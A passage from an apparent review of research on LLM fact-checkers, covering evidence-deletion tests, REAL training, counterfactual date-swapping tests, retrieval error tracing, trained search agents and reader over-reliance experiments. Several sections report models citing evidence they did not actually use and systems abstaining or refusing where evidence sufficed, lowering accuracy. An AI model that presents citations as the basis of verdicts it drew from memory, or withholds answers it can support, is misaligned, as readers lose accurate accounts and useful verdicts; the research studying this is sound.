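| | Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.71 | 68.89 | 99.74 | 89.17 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.05 | 44.72 | 92.81 | 74.30 |

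No model came close to the ideal after the first deletion. Llama kept more than half its accuracy on all four datasets. GPT-4o-mini was more accurate than Gemini and Qwen on every dataset but mostly less sensitive to the deletions. A developer who chose between these models by accuracy alone would tend to pick one whose verdicts depend less on the evidence it displays.

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model in the ordinary way, on FEVER claims with their evidence, which raised its accuracy on FEVER from 83.08% to 96.18%. Its strict accuracy, which also requires at least one correct evidence sentence, was 93.87%. These results are excellent by the usual measures for explainable fact-checkers, but the model's Immediate Sensitivity was 10.75. It still labelled about 86% of the claims correctly after the first deletion, and about the same share after the fourth.

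This model nearly always returns a correct verdict and cites a relevant sentence, but in most cases deleting that sentence would not have changed the verdict.

### Training a verifier to abstain

Deng and colleagues' remedy is a training method called Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning, or REAL. It turns each claim into two training examples. In one, the model reads the full list of sentences and should return the correct verdict with its evidence. In the other, the evidence is missing and the model should answer NEI and cite nothing. Training minimises

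$$L_{\text{REAL}}=-\log P(l^*,E^*\mid c,S)-\log P(\text{NEI},\varnothing\mid c,S\setminus E^*)$$

Here *c* is the claim, *S* the full list of sentences, *l*\* the reference verdict and *E*\* the reference evidence. *S* \ *E*\* is the list without that evidence, and ∅ means no citations. The first term shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the reference verdict and evidence. The second shrinks as it assigns more probability to abstaining.

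The second example would be wrong if the shortened list still contained good evidence that FEVER's annotators had missed, so the researchers first had three language models look for unmarked evidence. The sentences they added made little difference to sensitivity but helped the model cite correctly on other datasets. On SciFact, strict accuracy was 84.86% with the added sentences and 67.40% without them.

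The table compares three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The middle version had the added evidence but none of the examples with deletions.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: sensitivity | No deletions: accuracy | REAL: accuracy | REAL: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.18 | 10.75 | 96.06 | 95.66 | 99.06 |
| SciFact | 90.04 | 9.77 | 91.07 | 89.39 | 92.19 |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.45 | 3.92 | 84.79 | 74.86 | 95.58 |
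| Check-COVID | 87.91 | 9.24 | 91.08 | 88.90 | 92.64 |

Training greatly increases the model's sensitivity, including on three datasets it had never seen. On FEVER, the score of a version based on Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 59.95 to 99.04.

Deng and colleagues write that this does not reduce fact-checking performance. That is true compared with the same model before training, but less so compared with the other fine-tuned versions. On Climate-FEVER, REAL was almost ten points less accurate than the version given ordinary training. It was also less accurate on all four datasets than the version without deletions, a comparison that isolates the effect of the deletions. Outside Climate-FEVER, the losses are about two points or less and could be partly due to chance, since each version was trained only once.

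Some of the loss on Climate-FEVER may reflect justified caution. The dataset supplies isolated sentences from several sources, and any NEI answer counts as wrong in this evaluation. Usmanova and colleagues point out that the dataset's annotation instructions don't specify whether evidence must imply a claim or only be consistent with it. A model that learned to answer NEI when the evidence is weak would lose points wherever the annotators accepted such evidence as sufficient.

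REAL's near-perfect sensitivity on FEVER also comes from a test that closely resembles its training. Qiu and colleagues found a reason to be careful about such matches when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on NEI examples that contained only an empty placeholder in place of evidence. The model then scored perfectly on other placeholders, but its recognition of related but insufficient evidence fell from 96% to 1%. REAL's examples are much better than placeholders because they keep the rest of the document. Even so, the model may have learned to abstain when no sentence closely resembles the claim. Deleting a single date or adverb, as Atanasova and colleagues did, would be a harder test because nearly all of the relevant sentence remains.

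### What an unchanged verdict can mean

Deng and colleagues take unchanged verdicts as a sign that the models rely on parametric knowledge, but a model can keep its verdict for other reasons. The simplest is that good evidence remains, as in round 1 of the library example. In their first answers on FEVER, GPT-4o-mini and the untrained Llama model each cited about 70% of the reference sentences, so the first deletion often left some behind. FEVER's annotators had also missed valid evidence. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these cases from reliance on parametric knowledge.

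The later rounds of deletion help a little in telling memory from leftover evidence. On SciFact, GPT-4o-mini kept 37% of its accuracy after the first deletion and less than 1% after the fourth. Deleting text can't erase the model's memory, so verdicts based on memory alone should have lasted. Leftover evidence is a better explanation for the 37%, although a model might also be less likely to answer from memory once hardly any text is left. On FEVER, GPT-4o-mini and Llama still kept 22% and 32% of their accuracy after the last deletion. Memory is a more plausible explanation there, because FEVER's claims are based on Wikipedia and both models were probably trained on a great deal of it.

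Some evidence may remain even after the last round. If a model returns a verdict without citing anything, the program has nothing to delete, so the next round repeats the same question.

Deng and colleagues left out claims labelled NEI, so ordinary training never gave the fine-tuned Llama model an example in which NEI was the right answer. This explains why the model stopped answering NEI and kept returning verdicts, but not why those verdicts were correct for 86% of the claims, when guessing between two equally common labels would give about 50%. The model must have been getting information from the remaining sentences, from memory or from the wording of the claims, which is known to give away many labels in FEVER. Testing the same model on the claims alone would show how well it does without any accompanying text.

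The exclusion also means nobody knows how REAL handles claims that had insufficient evidence from the start, which are the ones a fact-checker most needs it to recognise.

Finally, all four models were small or old by late 2026, so Deng and colleagues' percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. The contrast between the two ways of training the same Llama model doesn't depend on its age. Stronger models can also depart from what they remember when given evidence. In Usmanova and colleagues' test on AVeriTeC, badly chosen passages made Claude Opus 4.8 miss many answers it could give without any evidence.

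### Changing the evidence instead of deleting it

Deleting the cited evidence gives a model nothing that contradicts its memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) instead replaced a number in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the model the same question again. The model has used the passages if it gives the false number, and its memory if it repeats the original.

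By this test, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, and it also kept more than half of its accuracy when Deng and colleagues deleted its evidence. The tasks differ, since Abbas and colleagues used open questions rather than claims, but most likely Llama usually follows a passage that gives an answer and often supplies its own answer when no passage does. Qwen2.5-7B behaved much the same way in Abbas and colleagues' test. For 220 answers, it could produce the original value without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of them.

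They also measured how far the probability of an answer fell when they removed a passage. The drop was a poor guide to whether the answer came from memory, scoring between 0.54 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They suggest that removing a passage weakens the support for every possible answer, while altering a fact forces the model to choose between two answers.

When a test alters facts, the result depends partly on how implausible the changes look. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the new date was two to five years from the original, and 16.3% of the time when it was more than a century off. An early version of the experiment also left the true dates in the passage titles, where models could read them, and this roughly doubled the apparent reliance on memory.

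A verdict can therefore depend on evidence in two ways: it can follow the evidence provided, and it can disappear when that evidence is removed. REAL trains the second kind of dependence. VitaminC's paired sentences were built to test whether a model changes its verdict when the evidence is reversed, but Deng and colleagues did not use them to test a model trained with REAL.

Readers can't tell from the citations whether a model answered from memory or from the passages. In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory had a citation, about the same share as the answers from passages. An entailment model that checked the citations did no better than chance at distinguishing the two kinds of answer.

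### Looking inside the model

Deng and colleagues examined the model's neurons for traces of memory. They first gave the model claims with evidence and told it to rely strictly on that evidence, then gave it claims alone and told it to use general knowledge. For each condition, they identified the most active neurons, which together produced 90% of the total signal. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%. The researchers interpret the neurons specific to the claim-only condition as a sign of remembered knowledge.

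The difference in activity could also arise because the two prompts have different instructions and only one contains a document. Some neurons may respond to the instructions or the document and have nothing to do with remembered facts. The researchers did not switch any neurons off to see whether the verdict would change, so the comparison shows only that activity differs.

Their second analysis follows the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it has computed just before it starts to answer. Let **h**⁽⁰⁾ be this state with the full evidence, **h**⁽ʳ⁾ the state after *r* deletions and **h**⁽ᴷ⁾ the state with the claim alone. The measure compares two directions:

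$$\text{Dir}^{(r)}=\cos\left(\mathbf{h}^{(r)}-\mathbf{h}^{(0)},\ \mathbf{h}^{(K)}-\mathbf{h}^{(0)}\right)$$

A value of 1 means that the deletions move the model directly towards its claim-only state, and 0 means that the two directions are unrelated. For the untrained Llama model, the value rose with each deletion on FEVER, SciFact and Check-COVID, though the rise on SciFact was small, from 0.427 to 0.456. The value stayed flatter with REAL. On Climate-FEVER, the results for the two models overlapped.

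Some movement in this direction is inevitable, because a prompt with fewer sentences is more like a prompt with none. The flatter line for REAL suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. But the state just before the answer largely reflects the answer the model is about to give. After deletions, the untrained model often returns a definite verdict, as we would expect from the claim alone, while the REAL model returns NEI, so their states would probably diverge even if memory played no part. Both analyses are consistent with reliance on memory, but the deletions are stronger evidence because they test how changing the input affects the verdict.

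### Should a verifier abstain when it knows the answer?

A system should arguably abstain when its cited evidence is removed, because readers can check only what they can see. A model's memory also goes out of date. For example, a model trained before Simona Halep won Wimbledon would have no record of her win. If a verdict depends on the displayed passage, a reader can at least discover when it is wrong.

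Vazhentsev and colleagues object that systems built around retrieval leave much of a model's knowledge unused and are limited by the documents they find. Usmanova and colleagues' test of Claude Opus 4.8 on 55 claims from ClimateCheck gives this some support. The model labelled 69.1% correctly from the claim alone and 70.9% with the reference evidence, so even the best evidence barely improved its accuracy. With passages from a simple search, accuracy fell to 60.0%.

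Forced abstention can also reduce accuracy. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports on models that their developers had trained to refuse whenever the retrieved documents do not contain the answer. One model's answer accuracy fell from 57.9% to 24.5%, although the benchmark accepts answers from memory and so penalises the models for refusing as they were trained to. The training did not improve the trade-off between answering and abstaining, since the models avoided some wrong answers only by giving up some correct ones.

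According to *Sufficient Context* (2024), language models answer many questions correctly when the supplied text is insufficient, but they also often make up an answer when they should abstain. Always letting them answer isn't safe, because it is difficult to tell the correct answers from the made-up ones.

One compromise is to search only when the model is unsure. The system in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) sorts claims by how certain the model is and how consistent its reasoning is, to avoid unnecessary searches. In an explainable system, however, the claims the model is surest about would come with no evidence, so its confident errors would be the hardest for readers to catch.

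Training a model to always follow its evidence isn't enough either, because the evidence may be wrong. If a search returns a propaganda site, a verifier that ignores what it already knows will repeat the propaganda and cite it accurately. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) separates two abilities: resisting misleading evidence when the model's prior belief is right, and accepting accurate evidence when that belief is wrong. A model that answers well from memory doesn't necessarily handle these conflicts well.

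The better solution is probably to base the verdict only on the evidence and add a separate note when the evidence conflicts with what the model learned in training. Some models already do this without being trained to. When Abbas and colleagues altered the passages, in about a quarter of cases Qwen2.5-14B reported the false value, gave the value it had learned and disputed the source. Smaller models in the same family almost never did. Readers who see such a note know there is a discrepancy to check, and the verdict still rests on text that anyone can read.

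When a system correctly returns NEI (not enough information), that verdict can also trigger another search, which helps only if it finds better evidence. In Usmanova and colleagues' tests, a second search helped Claude Opus 4.8 on AVeriTeC, but on ClimateCheck its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 56.4%.

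## Tracing errors from the evidence store to the verdict

When a system answers "not enough information" (NEI) to a claim that annotators could settle, it may have failed to find the evidence or failed to use it. A second search can help only if the first one missed something, but the system's score doesn't show which failure occurred. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish the two. They saved the passages the system found, the passages the verifier read and its first verdict, and looked for the reference evidence at each point.

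The system has five stages. Retrieval returns passages for a query, and search control chooses the queries and determines whether to search again. A selection step then picks at most eight passages for the verifier, which gives a verdict that validation rules may change. The main experiment used the nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, a small open model, as the verifier and to make the search decisions.

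The 293 claims came from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, and the system checked each one against a small evidence store and a full one. The small stores held only reference evidence: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and for AVeriTeC the questions and answers that annotators had written for the claim. Almost any search of the small stores finds the evidence, so most of the remaining errors must arise after the search. The full stores held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, 55 million passages from archived web pages.

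### Five ways to search

The paper explains search control with an invented claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France". Checking it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The last passage is hard to find because it shares only the word "France" with the claim.

| Controller | How it searches | The Acme claim |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Searches once, using the claim as the query | May find all three passages or only some |
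| Adaptive gate | Asks the model after a search whether a fact is missing, for up to three rounds | After finding the first two passages, can ask which country Alder is in |
| Question ledger | Writes up to three questions, searches for each, then follows up on open ones | Might ask who founded Acme and where that person was born |
| Dependency controller | Plans up to four steps and puts each checked answer into the next query | Must get "Mira" from a source before asking where Mira was born |
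| Tool agent | Chooses its own searches, reads passages and decides when to stop | Might look up Acme, then Mira, then Alder |

More searching can make the system drop a passage it had already selected, because it chooses the eight passages again whenever it finds new ones. For example, a new passage about French companies could replace the one about Alder.

The researchers tried BM25, dense retrieval and a hybrid of the two, which merges their ranked lists by reciprocal-rank fusion:

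$$\text{score}(d)=\sum_{L\ni d}\frac{1}{60+r_L(d)}$$

Here *r* is the position of passage *d* in list *L*, counted from zero. If the Alder passage is tenth in one list and second in the other, it scores 1/69 + 1/61, or about 0.031. A passage that comes first in one list and is missing from the other scores 1/60, or about 0.017. Another model then reranks the merged list.

### Errors with the evidence in plain view

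Of the 293 claims, 228 had reference evidence. In the small stores, a single pass of hybrid search gave the verifier a complete set of that evidence for 226 of them. This left almost nothing for the other controllers to find, and none was more accurate than the single pass. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with the small stores and then with the full ones. All the controllers used hybrid retrieval except the tool agent, which chose its own method.

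| Controller | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim (small stores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 81.0 → 62.0 | 74.2 → 57.0 | 65.0 → 36.0 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Adaptive gate | 81.0 → 65.0 | 68.8 → 55.9 | 65.0 → 34.0 | 2.1–2.5 |
| Question ledger | 81.0 → 63.0 | 69.9 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 37.0 | 4.4–4.6 |
| Dependency controller | 67.0 (small only) | 51.6 (small only) | 45.0 (small only) | 7.9–9.8 |
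| Tool agent | 80.0 → 66.0 | 66.7 → 51.6 | 65.0 → 42.0 | 4.3–7.2 |

Differences of a few points mean little here. When the researchers repeated the single pass on the small stores, the verifier changed its verdict on 20 claims, even though its input was identical for every claim. The dependency controller's losses are too large to be explained by this variation. The controller needs a correctly formatted plan, answer and quotation at every step. The small model often failed to produce these, and the scoring counted each failure as an error.

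With the small stores, the single pass gave the wrong answer on 62 claims that had reference evidence. For 56 of these, the verifier had a complete set of that evidence. The most common error, made on 34 claims, was to answer NEI when the correct verdict was "supported" or "refuted". The verifier had complete evidence for 33 of the 34. It abstained on 15 of those 33, and on the other 18 it gave a different verdict, which a validation rule changed to NEI.

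The abstentions seem to reflect a stricter standard of proof than the annotators used. One passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the verifier did not count this as proof that it isn't a horror film. That is reasonable, since a film can be both. The abstentions were harder to justify for four AVeriTeC claims that came from satirical or fabricated news. The verifier had evidence of where the claims came from but abstained on the grounds that the passages didn't cover the event itself. Human fact-checkers regularly refute claims by tracing them to such sources. These explanations are tentative, because Claude proposed them from the saved replies and no independent annotator checked them.

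### Labor Day and the validation rules

One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the reference sentence, according to which the holiday honours those contributions. The verifier marked the passage as refuting the claim and gave the same conclusion in its written reasoning, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. A validation rule found no supporting passage for this verdict and changed it to NEI.

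The rules are meant to stop the system from making claims it can't support with a passage. The table shows their effect on the single pass with the small stores.

| Rule | What it requires | Verdicts changed to NEI | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | A "supported" or "refuted" verdict needs a passage that the verifier marked the same way with enough confidence | 9 | 3 | 1 |
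| Coverage | For "supported", the verifier must report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict declaration | "Conflicting evidence" needs passages on both sides, and passages on both sides need that verdict | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Attribution review | If the claim has a word such as "said", a second model call checks who said what and when | 10 | 7 | 1 |

The rules barely changed accuracy on the two Wikipedia datasets, but on AVeriTeC they lowered it from 71% to 65%, slightly below the 66% a program would score by always answering "refuted". Most of the drop came from the attribution review, which is triggered by words on a list of reporting verbs. One claim said that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by March 11, 2020. The verifier correctly refuted it with a passage stating that there were no confirmed cases on that date, but the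 word "declared" triggered a review that rejected the verdict. Another claim, that 35% of revenue "goes to states", triggered a review because the program mistook "states" for a verb.

In the Labor Day case, the verifier's reply contained the right answer, but the rule discarded it. The same kind of contradiction occurred in five of the 33 cases, and taking the verdict from the marked passages would have corrected all five. When the researchers gave ten models identical evidence, eight of them produced a total of 27 such contradictions. The marked passages pointed to the correct verdict in 19 of the 27, so this repair would usually help but would sometimes replace an abstention with a wrong verdict.

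The rules are worth keeping despite the lost accuracy, because a verdict with no matching passage gives readers nothing to check, even if it is right. But a review that treats a noun as a verb doesn't protect readers. The rules also don't test whether a verdict depends on its evidence.

### The same claims with the full collections

With the full stores, the single pass lost 19 points of accuracy on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC.

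On the Wikipedia claims, missing evidence explains little of the loss. Of the 128 claims with reference evidence, the system got 101 right with both stores, even though the number whose complete evidence reached the verifier fell from 127 to 109. Nearly all the loss was on NEI claims, where correct verdicts fell from 49 to 14 out of 65. For most of these claims, the small stores had contained nothing on the subject, so abstaining was easy. Wikipedia has plenty of related text, and the verifier usually treated it as enough for a definite verdict. Some of those verdicts may be justified, since FEVER's annotators missed valid evidence, but the researchers didn't check them.

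On AVeriTeC, poor retrieval was a much bigger problem. The store contained every cited page for only 39 of the 99 claims whose annotations cite web pages, and the verifier received all the cited pages for just six. But accuracy also fell by 33 points on those 39 claims. One likely reason is that the small stores contained answers that annotators had written with the verdict in mind, while the full stores contained ordinary page text. The 29-point drop therefore reflects the difficulty of both finding evidence and reading it.

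No controller recovered the loss. In a repeat run with less random variation, the adaptive gate corrected seven of the single pass's verdicts and introduced one new error. The question ledger corrected 21 and introduced 19 errors, and the tool agent corrected 34 and introduced 24. In the first run, the tool agent made eight to eleven model calls per claim but gave the verifier complete reference evidence for fewer claims than the single pass did, partly because it found some of that evidence and then left it out.

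The researchers had used all 293 claims while developing the system, so they also compared the single pass and the tool agent on 714 new Wikipedia claims. The agent was 1.5 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 5.2 points worse to 2.1 points better, so it is unlikely to help much on Wikipedia claims. They did not run a similar follow-up on AVeriTeC, where the agent had been six to seven points ahead on 100 claims. That lead could be due to chance.

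### Dividing the verdict among several roles

If a verifier misreads evidence it already has, a developer can use more computation for reading. In their separate study of roles and model sizes, Pavlíček and colleagues compared ways of doing this on 300 AVeriTeC claims with fixed evidence. One is the Tribunal, their stricter procedure with checked quotations for and against the claim. An auditor judges the quotations without knowing which side put them forward. The table shows results with the same 9-billion-parameter model in every role.

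| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 186 | 3,754 |
| Majority of five readings, with the passages reordered | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 |
| One reading, replaced by the Tribunal's verdict if it reaches one | 195 | about 21,000 |

Asking the same model five times worked as well as the best use of the Tribunal and cost slightly less. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for 23 small models on maths and general-knowledge questions. Debate between copies of a model did better than a single answer, but no better than a majority vote over nine independent answers. Neither result shows how useful systems such as the one in *Tool-MAD* (2026) are, because their debating agents retrieve new evidence in every round, which changes what the models can read.

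The Tribunal's outcome depended mostly on which model was the auditor. Two versions with the same auditor ended the same way on 85% to 95% of the claims, whichever models had proposed the findings. One claim named two men jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but gave no names. The 9-billion-parameter auditor accepted this as support, but two larger auditors did not, so their versions abstained. The reference label is "supported", but abstaining was defensible by the standard of sufficiency, because a reader with only that passage could not confirm the names.

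The Tribunal has an advantage over a vote because it leaves a record of checked quotations, but a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant. When the researchers withheld the reference evidence for the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, the Tribunal labeled the claim refuted and quoted a passage about a prank website called React 365. The passage belonged to a different claim and shared only the number 365 with this one.

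Its rules could also block a sound conclusion, as the validation rules did in the other experiment. For the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, the evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. One version's auditor confirmed that these figures refuted the claim, but a rule rejected the finding because the claim didn't state a time period.

### Agents trained to search

The search controllers in the tracing experiment used a model that was given instructions but not trained for the task. *OpenFC* presents a search agent that was trained for it. The agent is based on Qwen3-8B and can search the web or open a page up to 30 times per claim. Fact-checking sites are blocked, as are pages published after the claim.

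The developers trained Qwen3-8B in two stages. First, they had a larger model work through claims while GPT-5.1 reviewed its steps and corrected poor ones before they took effect. They kept 4,361 runs that reached the right verdict after more than three searches or page visits, and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning on claims that Qwen3-8B still got wrong in at least one of three attempts. They mainly rewarded correct verdicts, with small bonuses for correct formatting and for avoiding unnecessary searches.

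| | Untrained, with the same tools | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on six datasets | 50.6% | 57.7% | 70.4% |
| Searches and page visits per claim | 2.3 | 9.9 | 9.1 |

The second stage raised accuracy by almost 13 points with slightly fewer searches, so the gain can't come from searching more. The queries improved. On a dataset of numerical claims, the share of searches and page visits that exactly repeated an earlier one fell from 8.3% to 0.2%. The model may also have become better at reading evidence, or learned which verdicts are common in each dataset. Both stages together added an average of 25 points on the three datasets used in training and 14 on the other three, a difference that could partly reflect learning which verdicts are common.

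*OpenFC* measures only whether the verdict is right, and the agent's reward ignores whether the evidence justifies it. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, made the evidence part of the reward for an agent that searches a fixed collection up to three times:

$$R=2w\cdot\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}=y]+\frac{|\hat{E}\cap E|}{|\hat{E}\cup E|}+R_{\text{format}}$$

As before, *y* and *E* are the reference verdict and evidence, and *ŷ* and *Ê* are the agent's. The weight *w* is 1 if the agent returned all the reference evidence, 0.5 if it returned more than half, and 0 otherwise. A correct "supported" verdict therefore earns nothing if the agent returned the wrong passages. The weight is always 1 for NEI claims, which often have no evidence to find.

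Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model this way raised its label accuracy on FEVER from 62.8% to 69.6%. The share of claims with both the right verdict and the right evidence rose from 19.0% to 49.1%, and a test of verdicts alone would have missed most of that improvement. Ordinary searches can also collect only passages that agree with the claim, so *ToE* (2026) gives its agent a specific action for seeking counter-evidence.

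### Search instructions from professional fact-checkers

An agent can also improve without training if it gets better instructions. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) turned the published guidelines of fact-checkers at the news agency AFP into short files that an agent can open when it needs them. They added the files to an existing fact-checking agent and tested it with four language models on 491 AVeriTeC claims. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the model.

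With GPT-4o, the guidance raised accuracy from 70.8% to 74.8%. Using it only during the search raised accuracy by three points. To check a claim that Donald Trump had made vaccines voluntary in the United States, the guided agent searched for his exact statements and official records. It found that public-health powers lie mainly with state and local governments, and correctly refuted the claim.

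The guidance can also make an agent too cautious. When checking a claim that 52% of Nigerians live in urban areas, the guided agent found an estimate of 53.52% for 2022 and a 2020 speech giving 52%. It answered "not enough information" (NEI) because it had no statistics for 2020, while the unguided agent accepted the estimate as close enough and matched the reference verdict. The guidance also raised the cost with GPT-4o from about one cent per claim to seven.

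These gains are compatible with the finding that extra searching brought no clear benefit. With about 100 claims per dataset, the tracing experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly eight to twelve points, so it would probably have missed a gain as small as the one from AFP's guidelines. The setting also matters, because one search already finds most of the reference evidence for Wikipedia claims, while the evidence is much harder to find for AVeriTeC, where the untrained tool agent showed its possible gain. *OpenFC*'s much larger improvement came from training the model, which was not part of the tracing experiment.

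The studies also agree on the value of good evidence. Usmanova and colleagues found that replacing retrieved passages with reference evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points, and they call retrieval the main bottleneck. The tracing experiment found about the same difference in the other direction, a drop of 17 to 29 points. It is still unclear how much of the improvement in the newer agents comes from finding better evidence, because *OpenFC* and Chen and colleagues report verdict accuracy but not whether the reference evidence reached the verifier.

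## Experiments on readers shown evidence or explanations

A more accurate system helps readers only if they accept its correct verdicts and reject its wrong ones. Researchers test this by asking people to judge claims with different kinds of help. The main danger they look for is over-reliance, or accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

### Five kinds of help with the same claims

For *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) recruited 80 crowdworkers and gave each 20 claims, half true and half false. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of statements people wrote from Wikipedia pages in order to fool others. Each claim needed at least two sentences of evidence.

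The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a dense retriever ranked highest. A third saw an explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) generated from those paragraphs, with a verdict and the reasons for it. A fourth saw two ChatGPT texts side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. The last group saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation.

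ChatGPT's single explanations gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims. The table shows participants' accuracy separately for claims with right and wrong explanations, including for groups that never saw the explanations.

| Help | All claims | Claims with a right explanation | Claims with a wrong explanation | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
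| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Arguments for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% | – |
| Paragraphs and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

The two approximate figures are averages of the next two columns, weighted by the 78% and 22% of claims in each.

Explanations raised readers' accuracy about as much as paragraphs of evidence did, and took less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, readers were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who judged the same claims without help. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. When asked for their reasons, many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted the explanation.

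Readers who resisted a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

The paragraphs were safer because they contained no verdict to copy, but they totaled nearly 1,900 words per claim and lacked part of the evidence for almost a fifth of the claims. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people shown the paragraphs were right 54% of the time, only slightly better than guessing, though this may be because those claims were harder.

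Showing readers arguments for and against a claim reduced over-reliance but made correct explanations less useful, since readers had to choose between two fluent texts. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The argument against it contained his correct rank, fifth, while the argument for it only repeated the claim.

Si and colleagues conclude that adding explanations to the paragraphs brings no benefit over the paragraphs alone. But with 16 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points, and the combination has the highest weighted average in the table. The combination clearly failed to protect people from wrong explanations, even though the evidence was on the same screen.

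Whether explanations or paragraphs are better on average depends on how often the model is right. If *p* is that share and readers behave as they did here, their accuracy would be

$$A_{\text{explanation}}=0.87p+0.35(1-p),\qquad A_{\text{paragraphs}}=0.79p+0.54(1-p)$$

Readers would be equally accurate with explanations and with paragraphs when *p*, the share of cases the model gets right, is about 0.70. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they would be about 84% accurate with explanations and 78% with paragraphs. These estimates are rough, because people may become less careful with a model that seldom errs, and its remaining errors may be harder to spot. They suggest that the case against explanations is weaker for accurate models, except where a single wrong verdict could do serious harm.

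### Why ChatGPT's fact-checks did not help

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 2,159 Americans, chosen to match the population. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, half true and half false, with an equal number favouring each party. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it.

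Within each of these groups, some people saw only the headlines, some saw ChatGPT 3.5's assessment below each one, some could click to reveal it, and some saw short fact-checks written by a human. The outcome was discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 30% of the false ones has a discernment of 30 points.

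ChatGPT had no web search and was much better at rejecting false headlines than at confirming true ones:

| | Judged true | Judged false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, counts "unsure" as wrong and puts the model's accuracy at 52%.

Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who always saw ChatGPT's assessments than among those who saw none, a difference that could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. Nearly all of that gain came from true headlines, which people believed 15.6 points more often, while belief in false headlines hardly changed. This largely explains why ChatGPT's assessments did not improve discernment. ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 false headlines, but even human fact-checks barely reduced belief in these, and it confirmed only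 three of the true headlines, where there was more room for improvement.

Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. Together, these six headlines account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. The rise is more surprising than the fall, but ChatGPT often expressed uncertainty by writing that something was possible but that it had no information about it, and a reader could easily take "possible" as mild support. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were only two such headlines, but it suggests that the wording of a "not enough information" verdict matters. Saying that the search found no evidence for the claim is less likely to sound like an endorsement.

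The comparison with human fact-checks isn't entirely fair. The human ones were always right, told readers whether the publisher was trustworthy, and were shown to participants recruited a year later. The experiment therefore shows that consistently accurate fact-checks helped, while ChatGPT's, which were right about only 21 of the 40 headlines, didn't. It provides little evidence on whether people respond differently to fact-checks from a human and from a machine.

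Among people who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's assessment of a false headline, those who opened it were more likely to believe the headline, even when ChatGPT had labeled it false. Opening the assessment probably didn't cause the belief. People may look up headlines they are already inclined to accept, and then ignore an answer they don't like.

### Experiments with newer models

Both studies used a model from 2023, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how accurate current systems are. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) gave 705 Americans a live chatbot based on GPT-5.1 that could search the web. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines, asked the chatbot at least one question about each, and rated the headlines again. The chatbot gave a verdict, a short explanation and links to at least three sources.

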